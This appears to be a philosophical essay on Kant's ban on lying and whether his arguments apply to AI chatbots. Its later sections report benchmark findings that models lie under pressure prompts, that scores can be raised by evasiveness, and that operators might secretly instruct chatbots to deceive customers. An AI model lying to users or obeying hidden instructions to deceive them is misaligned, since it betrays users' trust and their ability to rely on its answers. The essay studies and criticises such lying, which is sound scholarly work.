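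This defence explains why Kant could be stricter about lying than about violence, since a person can strike an attacker without endangering his own capacity to think truthfully. It also explains why a record of honesty does not entitle anyone to an exception. Kant says that virtue is always in progress and yet always starts again from the beginning (6:409), so a man who has been honest for forty years can still deceive himself.

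Steps 1 and 2 support only a ban on lying to oneself, so the argument depends most on step 5, which has to extend the ban to lying to others. This extension is sometimes convincing. Suppose a builder forgets to order a client's windows and tells her that the supplier let him down. He tells himself that he is lying to spare her the worry of having hired a careless builder. If he may lie whenever his motive is kind, he will often deceive himself about his motive.

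The householder's case is different because the most important facts are about the threat, not his motives. Anyone in the room could see that a man with a drawn sword is hunting the householder's friend. A rule could permit people to lie, whatever their motives, whenever a killer demands to know where his victim is. If the householder lies only out of fear, he deserves less credit, but the rule still permits his lie.

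People can also deceive themselves while following a strict rule. A householder who betrays his friend because he fears the murderer can tell himself that he did it out of respect for truth. The argument is a good reason to keep permissions to lie narrow and to make them depend on facts that other people could check. It would rule out every permission only if every lie to another person involved a lie to oneself, and a swindler who admits to himself that he is robbing a widow is evidence against that.

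### Should moralists exaggerate?

Allen Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie reviewed essay*, argues that life is too complicated for any moral rule simple enough to be useful to hold without exception. But people are prone to self-deception, and when they hear that a rule has exceptions, they tend to use this to excuse doing wrong, so a moralist may have good reason to make the rule sound stricter than it is. Wood cites Kant's advice not to teach children that there are necessary lies, because they would soon treat the smallest excuse as a necessity. He thinks that politicians are worse than children in this respect, and that those who defend lying by talking about murderers at the door will also lie when there is no murderer.

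Wood (2007), in *Lies*, a chapter of *Kantian Ethics*, reads some of Kant's statements about the duty to oneself as "warranted rhetorical exaggeration". Timmermann objects that Kant would then have been lying about lying. He connects the problem to what the philosopher Samuel Scheffler called the paradox of deontology, which asks why nobody may break a moral rule once to prevent several other people from breaking it. If Wood is right, Kant broke his own rule to prevent others from breaking it, although he says that a good end cannot excuse a lie.

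Wood could answer that readers recognise an exaggeration and discount it, as a son does when his mother says she has told him a thousand times to shut the door. But readers who discounted Kant's words would conclude that some lies are permissible, which the exaggeration was supposed to prevent. Wood has given a good reason for teachers to speak strictly, but it is much weaker evidence that Kant did not mean what he wrote.

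Wood also tries to show that Kant's ban, read as a matter of law, hardly ever applies to answering the murderer. He takes a declaration in law to be a statement that others are entitled to rely on as true, such as sworn testimony or a term in a contract. A murderer is not normally entitled to a declaration, so a false answer to him would be an untruth but not a lie. If he extorts a declaration by force, a false one is a necessary lie, which Wood thinks Kant permits. The ban would then apply only when someone cannot avoid making a declaration but nobody is extorting it, and Wood doubts that the householder could ever be in that position.

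Wood himself quotes a passage (8:426) in which Kant condemns a false declaration even to someone who "unjustly compels me to make the declaration". This is hard to reconcile with the permission, for which Wood's evidence comes from the lectures of the 1770s.

Wood offers a witness in court as a better test of Kant's principle. A prosecutor asks her a question, and she knows that a truthful answer will lead the jury to convict her innocent friend of murder. Wood thinks she should tell the truth, unless the court is illegitimate or the trial is a sham. He imagines a witness who swears to tell the truth unless she believes that lying will produce a more just outcome, and no jury could rely on anything such a witness said.

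This argument strongly supports a very strict rule in court, where judges and juries have to rely on what witnesses swear. It does not extend to the case of the murderer, because nobody needs to be able to rely on the answers householders give to murderers. Wood's rule also has an exception for sham trials, so even in court it does not ban every lie.

He also compares lying with torture. A terrorist who has tortured others may be in no position to complain if someone tortures him, but torturing him would still be wrong because of what torture is. Likewise, a lie to a murderer could be wrong even though the murderer has no right to complain. But torture inflicts terrible suffering, while the householder's lie only frustrates a murderer's plan, so someone could accept an exceptionless ban on torture and still reject one on lying.

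### An ideal and a rule for bad circumstances

Korsgaard found that the universal law formula permits the householder to lie to a murderer who hides his purpose, while the humanity formula forbids the lie. She accepts both results and gives each formula a different role. She follows John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which Rawls first asks what a perfectly just society would be like if everyone did their part, and then what people should do when some do not, or when conditions are too poor for such a society. In a very poor country, for example, he would allow some temporary inequality if it helped create conditions in which everyone could enjoy equal liberty.

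Korsgaard reads the humanity formula as an ideal for how people should treat one another in everyday life, which includes never lying. If living up to this ideal would make a person a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and he may depart from it as long as he stays within the limits of the universal law formula. She compares this with Kant's view of war, in which he wanted lasting peace but did not expect a country to let its enemies overrun it in the meantime.

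Korsgaard thinks the householder not only may lie but should. He has a duty to help his friend, and he owes it to himself not to let a murderer exploit his honesty. Kant feared that a liar turns himself into a speaking machine, but Korsgaard thinks the murderer treats the householder as one by counting on him to answer truthfully. The householder may still regret the lie, because it falls short of how he wants to treat people.

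Korsgaard's theory also addresses a common worry about exceptions. If people may lie whenever honesty would have very bad consequences, it is hard to explain why they may not lie when the consequences would be only slightly bad. Her exception depends on whether honesty would make someone a tool of evil, so a salesman may not lie just because the truth would cost him a lot of money.

Timmermann objects to allowing the householder to lie only if the murderer is deceitful. In the traditional versions of the story, the murderer arrives openly with a weapon in his hand. If the householder may lie to a murderer who conceals his purpose, Timmermann sees no reason why he should not also lie to an honest one.

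In a footnote, Korsgaard says that if the murderer announces his purpose, the householder can only refuse to answer, unless the murderer extorts an answer by force, in which case the householder may lie in self-defence. This gives the right result in the worst cases, but it conflicts with her claim that the universal law formula applies in all circumstances. Murderers who forced people to answer would come to expect lies, so the maxim of lying to them fails her own test.

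The universal law formula is also too lenient in another of Korsgaard's examples. A philanthropist who wants to give money to people who meet certain criteria pretends to conduct a survey to find them. A man who does not qualify discovers the plan and lies to get some of the money. Since the philanthropist does not know that the man has seen through him, the lie would work even if everyone in the man's position told it. Korsgaard accepts that her argument cannot show this lie to be impermissible, although she sees nothing in its favour and thinks the man should tell the philanthropist that he knows about the plan. Most people would call the lie fraud. Her distinction between an ideal and a rule for bad circumstances is still useful, but the formula sets the lower limit in the wrong place.

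### Exceptions built into the duty

Herman looks for exceptions within the duty itself. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), she argues that Kant's tests give people presumptions against certain kinds of act. Someone thinking of deceiving another person therefore has a reason not to. A sufficiently serious moral reason can rebut that presumption, but his own advantage cannot.

*Duty and Deontology* offers a different account, in which perfect and imperfect are elements of one duty instead of two kinds of duty. The duty governing speech contains a perfect, or nearly perfect, constraint on lying, along with more open-ended responsibilities, such as not harming people with needless frankness. Herman thinks all of these protect people's capacity to direct their own lives. There is no reason to assume in advance that the same element always takes priority. An urgent need to protect someone's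 privacy, for example, can sometimes justify breaking a promise or telling a lie.

Suppose an employer asks a manager whether a colleague sees a psychiatrist. The manager knows that he does, and that the employer will take a refusal to answer as a yes. Kant would let her refuse to answer but wouldn't let her say no. Herman's account might let her say no, because both a truthful answer and a refusal would reveal something the colleague has a right to keep private.

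According to Sánchez Polo, Timmermann replies that Herman's appeal to ends does not respect the structure of Kant's system. He makes the same objection to Paton, who tried to allow exceptions by reinterpreting the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. The objection is persuasive as a point about what Kant believed. But Herman says she ultimately aims to abandon the distinction between types of duty, so pointing out that Kant kept it does not refute her.

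MacIntyre also proposes a rule that Kant would have rejected, but he accepts Kant's condition that any permission to lie must come from the same principle as the ban. It can't be an afterthought or come from a separate principle that could conflict with the ban. The shared principle has to forbid lying in almost every case and require it in rare ones.

MacIntyre starts with the case of a Dutch housewife during the German occupation. Just before the Nazis arrested her Jewish neighbour, she took in the neighbour's child and promised to bring it up. When an official asked whether all the children in the house were her own, she lied. MacIntyre cannot avoid the judgment that she would have failed in her duty to the child if she had done anything else.

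MacIntyre looks for a principle behind this judgment by asking what truthfulness is for. People need others to tell them honestly about their faults. They need to trust one another when they criticise the way they live together, and they need a check on their own fantasies. He concludes that people should be completely truthful in all their relationships. He allows lying to an aggressor only to protect such relationships, and only if no other effective defence would do less harm.

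The housewife's lie meets these conditions. Even if she could have killed the official, the Germans would have taken revenge on the whole community, including the children she was trying to protect. The householder's lie could meet them too, unless he had a less harmful way to stop the murderer.

MacIntyre's rule has a clear advantage over a list of exceptions, because the housewife lies for the same reason that she is truthful with her family and friends. But the rule depends heavily on who counts as an aggressor. The term plainly covers a murderer but not a mother who asks her adult son whether he has started drinking again. A journalist who is about to ruin a family by publishing its secrets is harder to classify.

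He also argues that people who refuse ever to lie or use force usually benefit from others who do. The Quakers who governed Pennsylvania in the early eighteenth century rejected all violence, but they had to defend the colony, so they hired other people to fight. A strict Kantian may similarly owe his safety to the lies of undercover police officers. This is embarrassing for him, but it does not prove that those lies are right, since people also benefit from injustices they had no part in and cannot escape.

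### Where to draw the line

According to Sánchez Polo, Timmermann thinks that anyone who relaxes an absolute constraint risks drawing arbitrary lines or sliding into consequentialism. If people may lie to save a life, it seems harsh to forbid a lie to save someone's sight, and only a little less harsh to forbid one to save a hand. Someone who keeps extending the exception may end up defending a lie to save a month's wages, having found no obvious place to stop.

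This is a real danger for a rule based only on how much harm a lie prevents. It is less serious for MacIntyre, whose rule depends on whether the liar is defending someone against an aggressor. Some cases are also clear even when the boundary is vague. Nobody can say exactly how much force a frightened person may use against a burglar, but he may certainly push the burglar away, and he may not shoot a burglar who is fleeing down the street.

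The strict view also has vague boundaries, for example around polite phrases and silence. It may let the householder mislead the murderer by saying truthfully that he saw his friend by the river, but not by saying falsely that his friend went there. That difference may look as arbitrary as any line between permissible and impermissible lies.

Even so, Kant's rule is easier to follow than the alternatives. A speaker nearly always knows whether he believes what he is saying. Under MacIntyre's rule, he must also judge who is an aggressor and whether another defence would do less harm, perhaps in a few seconds. This is a good reason for most people to rule out lying most of the time. But the Dutch housewife did not need a simpler rule, because she knew who the official was and what would happen to the child.

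Timmermann's book treats Kant's essay as a work about law. He leaves Kant's view that lying is always ethically wrong for later work, by himself or a colleague.

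## Which of Kant's grounds would apply to an artificial speaker?

An artificial speaker is an AI system whose statements people take as declarations. Many people take chatbots' replies this way when they ask about their health, their taxes or the news. The Dutch housewife knew that the child was not hers, chose to say otherwise, and could answer for what she had said. It is less clear that an AI system can do any of these things. Kant never discussed artificial speakers, but he did think about rational beings other than humans.

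### Beings that can only think aloud

Kant held that the command not to lie applies to all rational beings (4:389), but the beings he imagines in his *Anthropology*, who can think only aloud (7:332), could not break it. He says that "the ought is out of place" for a holy will, which by its nature always does right. A command not to lie seems equally out of place for beings that cannot lie. The duty therefore presupposes that a speaker can declare something other than what he thinks.

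Cohen (2008), in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*, calls these beings "sincere aliens" and notes that Kant did not envy them. He doubted that they could live in peace or respect one another unless they were "as pure as angels". Human beings get along partly because they can hide much of what they think. This ability makes tact and confidentiality possible, but Kant thought it tends to lead from pretence to deception and finally to lying.

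A language model, the kind of program behind most chatbots, can produce statements that differ from its thoughts, if it has anything like thoughts. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may make them look like an alien that cannot hide its thoughts, but much of the computation never appears in that text, and developers may hide the text from users. No one would want a hospital's chatbot to reveal everything in the patients' records, either.

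### What does a model believe?

For Kant, a liar declares something he does not think, so a statement is not a lie just because it is false. If a chatbot cites a court case that never happened, its answer resembles wrong directions from an honestly mistaken passer-by, unless something in the system represents the case as fictitious.

Some philosophers argue that language models cannot have beliefs. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) rejects several of their arguments and treats the question as largely empirical. It also examines two methods of measuring a model's beliefs, neither of which is a working lie detector.

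A simpler way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the capital.

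Consistency is not enough for belief, since an encyclopedia is consistent and nobody thinks it has beliefs. But a model can also use its information in new tasks, which is part of what people mean when they say that someone believes something. This may not be thinking in Kant's sense, but it makes it possible to distinguish what a system treats as true from what it states, and the question of lying could not arise without that distinction.

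### How MASK counts lies

MASK is a collection of 1,500 test cases, 1,000 of them public, that people wrote to tempt models into lying. A typical case works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a proposition whose truth they can check, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
2. They give the model a "pressure prompt", which describes a situation where a falsehood would be useful, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal.
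3. They separately ask the model about the proposition in neutral terms, three times over. For a yes-or-no proposition they also ask two related questions. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief.
4. Another language model works out which answer each reply supports, and a program compares the results. A reply under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie.

Step 4 does not depend on whether the statement is true. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the poverty rate was below 5%, but says under pressure that it was above 5%. The statement is true, but MASK still counts it as a lie, just as Kant counts the householder's statement as a lie even when it happens to be true. Ren and colleagues measure accuracy separately, by comparing the model's belief with the facts.

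The researchers tested 30 models. In the ten results they list, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. No model in their main comparison openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no stable belief. When they checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

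Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Later scores are evidence against a simple rule that bigger models lie more. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished cases, the best models lie about 4% of the time. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* infers from such scores that more capable models lie less, but admits that the correlation is not very strong.

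The results for 2026 vary widely. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of a report by the AI company Anthropic, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, however, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models and more often followed some instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's Code World Model scores about 45% and gpt-oss-120b scores 88.3%. These differences support Ren and colleagues' view that a model's honesty depends mainly on design and training choices, not on its capability.

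### Does MASK measure lying in Kant's sense?

The leaderboard score is the percentage of replies that are not lies, so evasive replies raise it. A model that states its belief in 50 cases out of 100, evades or has no belief in 30, and lies in 20 scores 80. A vaguer model that states its belief in only 40 cases, evades or has no belief in 45, and lies in 15 scores 85. *Smarter Models Lie Less* objects that a model can therefore improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent.

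Kant would accept part of this scoring, because a reticent speaker does not lie. He would have more trouble with how it treats a model that has no belief. If the model's neutral answers vary but it makes a firm claim under pressure, MASK does not record a lie. Kant counts feigned certainty as a lie, so a model that registers its own uncertainty could lie in this way without losing points.

It is also unclear whether some of the replies are the model's own declarations. In a third of the leaderboard's cases, the model has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or write disinformation on request. A press officer who requests a false statement knows it is false, and readers will attribute it to the company. The model is like a ghostwriter, who may well do wrong by helping a client lie but declares nothing to readers as his own view. The clearest candidates for lies in Kant's sense are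 the 27% of cases in which private instructions give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else.

Ren and colleagues adopt Mahon's definition of lying, which requires an intention to deceive, but they write that intention into the situations and don't test whether the model has it. This gap does not matter if Bacin is right that lying, for Kant, requires no such intention. They did avoid invented names like "ABC Company", because a model might treat an unrealistic prompt as a test in which its words would deceive nobody. A false statement made on that understanding would be more like an actor's line than a lie.

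MASK puts models under pressure, but models may also contradict themselves without it. Wu et al. (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, gave 16 models harmless questions and measured their bias towards a hidden objective and the inconsistency between what they appeared to believe and what they answered. For most models, the two measures rose together. Both also rose as the questions became harder, so the models may have been losing track of the problem rather than deceiving anyone.

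Kant's duty concerns whether a speaker lies, not whether it would be good at lying. A model with a high MASK score may still be good at deceiving people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their success as impostors in a game of hidden roles and found no statistically significant relationship, though a sample of 12 is too small to rule one out.

### Can a machine make a declaration?

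To lie in Kant's sense, a chatbot has to present a statement as what it thinks, and philosophers disagree about whether it can.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for making an assertion. The speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, since its function is to produce a likely next word. Further training for correctness may give its output a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model would still fail the second requirement, because assertion is a social practice in which speakers answer to one another. A person who loses a colleague's trust by lying will feel the loss, but it is doubtful that a chatbot loses anything when a user stops trusting it.

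*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of respect. It argues that people who talk cooperatively care about getting things right for each other, and that those who show this respect deserve it in return. Nobody owes a language model this respect, so it is not a partner in cooperative speech and cannot assert. Kant could not use this argument to define a declaration, although it sounds Kantian, because the borrower who lies to a lender makes a declaration without caring about getting things right for her. Kant would have to say that a declaring speaker must be *capable* of respect, which brings back the question of whether a machine is a moral being.

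Williams and Bayne (2024) take a middle position in *Chatting with Bots*, where they regard chatbots as "proto-assertors". They argue from the way assertion develops that there must be a stage between merely producing words and asserting in the full sense. A small child who says that the dog ate the biscuits is doing more than babbling, even if she cannot yet take full responsibility for the claim.

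People ordinarily use the word "lie" more broadly. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, told 333 participants a story about a hotel receptionist named Ken, who was human in some versions and an advanced robot in others. Ken thinks that the manager is in her office, but he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. When his statement was false, 92% judged that Ken had lied, whether he was human or a robot. When the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, making his statement true, 75% still said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also blamed the human and the robot about equally.

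Most of Kneer's participants therefore agreed with Kant that an accidentally true statement can be a lie. But they had read a story in which Ken "knows" and "thinks" certain things. The experiment shows that people will call a robot a liar once they accept that it has thoughts to hide. It doesn't show that any actual robot has such thoughts. Blaming a robot also doesn't satisfy Butlin and Viebahn's requirement if the robot has nothing to lose from being blamed.

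A chatbot's statements may be somebody else's. Butlin and Viebahn note that AI systems can produce proxy assertions on behalf of human beings, as a spokesman does for a firm. This account works well when a bank's chatbot states the interest rate, but less well when a general-purpose assistant tells a pupil why the Roman Republic fell, because nobody at the company that built the assistant has taken a view on that. Williams and Bayne reject proxy assertion as a general solution.

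### Do machines have duties?

Even a machine that could lie by Kant's definition might not do anything wrong by lying. In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) argue that machines cannot have Kantian duties:

1. Only a being that is free to act on reason, and could also fail to do so, has duties.
2. An AI system follows rules that programmers have chosen to please its users, so its ends come from outside it.
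3. It cannot do anything except what its programming determines.
4. It therefore has no free will or choice in Kant's sense, and so no duties.

Kant thinks animals have no duties because instinct determines what they do, and a holy will has none because it cannot go wrong. Manna and Nath think a machine likewise cannot act otherwise. At best, they argue, it acts in conformity with duty, like Kant's shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price because doing so is good for business. In their view, writing the categorical imperative into the program would not change this, because the system would follow it only as a means to the goals its makers had set. They conclude that humans must remain accountable for what machines do.

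Step 2 describes older programs better than today's language models, whose developers do not write a rule for each answer. But developers choose what to reward in training, so a defender of the argument can say that the model's ends still come from outside.

This defence faces the difficulty that human beings also owe their character to causes they did not choose. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that people are "made of mindless robots and nothing else", meaning their cells. List proposes that a person or machine has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those goals and beliefs. For List, whether a system meets these conditions depends on whether we need them to explain its behaviour well. Neither deterministic algorithms nor mechanical construction would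 rule out free will.

Kant would not accept this as freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:97) he compares a freedom that consists only in being moved by one's own ideas to the freedom of a turnspit, a roasting device that turns by itself once someone winds it. List's account may still explain how a machine could tell an *intentional* untruth, which Kant's definition of a lie requires, but it does not explain how a machine could have a duty.

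Kant himself gives the strongest reply to Manna and Nath. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, as Timmermann recounts, he uses a malicious lie as his example of an act that is both free and causally determined (A 554/B 582). We can trace the lie to the liar's upbringing, circumstances and shameless temperament, but we still blame him, because we also regard the act as coming from a character that does not belong to the world of natural causes. If a complete causal explanation does not excuse a human liar, then explaining a model's statements by its training cannot by itself prove that the model is unfree.

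This reply removes an obstacle but does not show that any machine is free. Kant thought that people know they are free because they are conscious that the moral law binds them. A chatbot may produce "I know that I ought not to lie", but a model trained on human writing would probably produce that whether or not it was conscious of anything.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) offers a test that does not depend on consciousness of this kind. Drawing on Rawls, it argues that an AI system is rationally autonomous if it has ends that it can articulate, defend and revise on reasonable grounds, and it warns against a standard too demanding for human beings. The test is reasonable for political purposes, but a Kantian will still ask whether the system revises its ends *because* of those grounds or has only learned to produce reasons that people accept. No experiment described here answers that question,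 and Kant denied that anyone could observe freedom even in another human being.

### The five grounds without a moral speaker

If AI systems have no duties, some of Kant's arguments may still apply to their developers and to the operators, such as shops and clinics, that offer them to the public.

| Ground | What it needs | Whom it could bind if the system has no duties |
|---|---|---|
| A lying maxim cannot be a universal law | A will that acts on maxims | Whoever decides what the system will say |
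| A lie uses the person deceived | Someone whose end the deception serves | The operator or developer who has that end |
| A lie misuses speech | A natural purpose of speech, or a promise to be sincere | A company that gives such a promise |
| A lie degrades the liar | A speaker with dignity | People who lie through the system |
| A lie weakens trust in declarations | Statements on which people rely | Developers and operators |

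Suppose a company has its chatbot tell customers who want to cancel a subscription that the cancellation page is out of order. The company's maxim is to keep people paying by having a chatbot lie to them. If every company did this, customers would stop believing chatbots about cancellations and the lie would stop working, so the maxim fails the universal law test. The test here applies to a human decision. Programs can also carry out versions of it, as Singh's proof showed, and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic of the universal law formula for use in artificial moral agents. But a program that derives "lying is prohibited" does not thereby gain a will that the prohibition binds. The test also keeps its known weakness, since a company with an unusual enough reason for lying could pass it, as the emigrant did.

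The argument about using people transfers most easily, because it concerns the position of the person deceived. The customer cannot agree to what the company is doing, whether a clerk or a chatbot tells her the page is out of order. Kant partly blamed the servant who lied on his master's orders. If the chatbot cannot share the blame, all of it falls on the people who gave the instruction.

When nobody asked for the deception, it is harder to say who has used the hearer merely as a means. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a deceiver must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. If a model does this without instructions, and has goals only in a thin sense, perhaps nobody has used the hearer this way, though the developer may have been careless. But if the developer learns of the problem and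 keeps selling the model as truthful, his profits depend on his customers' ignorance. A notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would not excuse him, because it warns them of errors, not deception.

Kant's argument from the purpose of speech applies poorly to a machine. A chatbot has no natural purposes, only the functions that people give it, and the same model may answer medical questions and write ghost stories. Using a tool against its designer's purpose, such as opening a paint tin with a screwdriver, is not wrong in itself. The version of the argument based on promising applies better, because a company that advertises an honest assistant makes a promise to the public and breaks it by secretly instructing the assistant to lie.

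The argument from dignity applies only to speakers who are moral beings. Kant objects that a liar uses himself as a speaking machine and so violates his dignity as a moral being, which an actual machine does not have. If some future system were a moral being, the argument would apply to it in full, and neither its developer nor its users could give it permission to lie. For now, the argument applies to people who lie through machines. A manager who has a chatbot claim to be a nurse called Anna is himself making a false declaration, even though the software delivers it.

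The same argument may restrict what people say *to* machines. Philosophy Talk's *Kant on Lying to Robots, Part II* asks whether someone may lie to a robot that comes to the door looking for innocent people on behalf of a tyranny. The Kant scholars the writer consulted said two duties were at stake, the speaker's duty to himself and the duty to uphold the system of law, but none of them gave a clear verdict. The writer thinks the lie is probably acceptable, because a tyranny's laws are not worth upholding and one can save a family with a clear conscience. Kant's definition at 8:426 suggests another answer, since it mentions only declarations to another *person*. On that definition, a false answer to the robot is a lie only if the officials who sent it are the real hearers, which they probably are.

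The argument from trust applies to any system whose statements people rely on, even if the system has no dignity or will. Courts have begun to hold operators responsible on a similar basis. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for false statements its website chatbot made to consumers. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, and a 2024 Canadian decision supports the same conclusion. Neither decision depends on whether a chatbot has beliefs. But these rulings protect consumers against false statements, whereas Kant's duty concerns insincere ones. If a practice's staff did not know what its chatbot was saying, the practice would not have lied, though it might still be liable.

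### One policy in millions of conversations

Kant's claim that a liar damages general trust in declarations is hard to believe about a single human lie. It is more believable when a developer decides how a chatbot will behave. In their *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) report that millions of people in Canada alone use AI chatbots every day.

Suppose an assistant holds 50 million conversations a day, and in one out of a thousand a customer is trying to cancel a subscription. If the developer lets the assistant lie to these customers, that single decision produces 50,000 lies a day. If each lie has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming public, a person who lies once will almost certainly get away with it, but the chance that at least one of the assistant's lies becomes public within a week is about 97%.

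Exposing a chatbot's lie would also damage trust more than exposing a person's. A customer who catches a clerk lying learns very little about other clerks. If she catches a chatbot lying, she and all its other users have reason to suspect that every copy would have told her the same thing. One decision to lie can therefore reduce trust in a large class of statements. This makes Kant's claim that a lie weakens trust in statements generally a plausible description of cause and effect.

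The causal version still falls short of Kant's conclusion. Distrust might stay with the assistant, or with chatbots in general, and never affect what tenants and landlords say to each other. The argument would come closer to Kant's concern about contracts if companies used chatbots to agree terms with customers. Honest errors would also reduce trust. If the assistant made a mistake in 1% of its conversations, it would produce 500,000 false statements a day, ten times the number of lies, so a developer who cared only about trust might do better to work on accuracy. And a policy of lying only to people who are plainly about to commit murder would affect so few conversations that it would hardly reduce anyone's trust, so a causal argument can't support a ban without exceptions, even though it can condemn a policy of lying on a large scale.

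It also assumes that a model follows a single policy, which a study of moral consistency gives some reason to doubt. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three models to judge closely related dilemmas from a fixed ethical standpoint. One standpoint was deontology, the family of theories to which Kant's belongs, and one kind of dilemma set truthfulness against consequences. They translated the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions between them. The rate of contradiction ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the standpoint and the dilemma. A model may therefore condemn every lie in one answer and permit one when the question changes slightly. However, the models were much smaller than the leading ones, and each gave only three answers to compare in each scenario. A model's answers about lying may also not match how often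 it lies.

Developers have some control over whether a model lies. A summary, also entitled *The MASK Benchmark*, reports that telling models to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12%, and that adjusting a model's internal activations improved it by about 14% in some cases. Neither method eliminated lying. Developers who know this cannot promise that a model will never lie, but they can still decide whether to permit lying.

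A permission to lie may do harm even where no lie follows. Operators usually instruct a chatbot in text that users do not see. If a developer lets operators instruct a chatbot to lie, a patient asking a clinic's chatbot about a drug cannot tell whether the clinic has done so, just as the miller could not tell whether the farmer's promise was sincere. She therefore has less reason to believe the answer, even if the clinic has instructed its chatbot to be scrupulously honest. This version of the trust argument doesn't depend on how many lies the chatbot tells or on whether it has a mind. But it applies only if the permission is broad and users cannot see when it is used, so it would not rule out a narrow, published exception that users could be sure did not apply to them.
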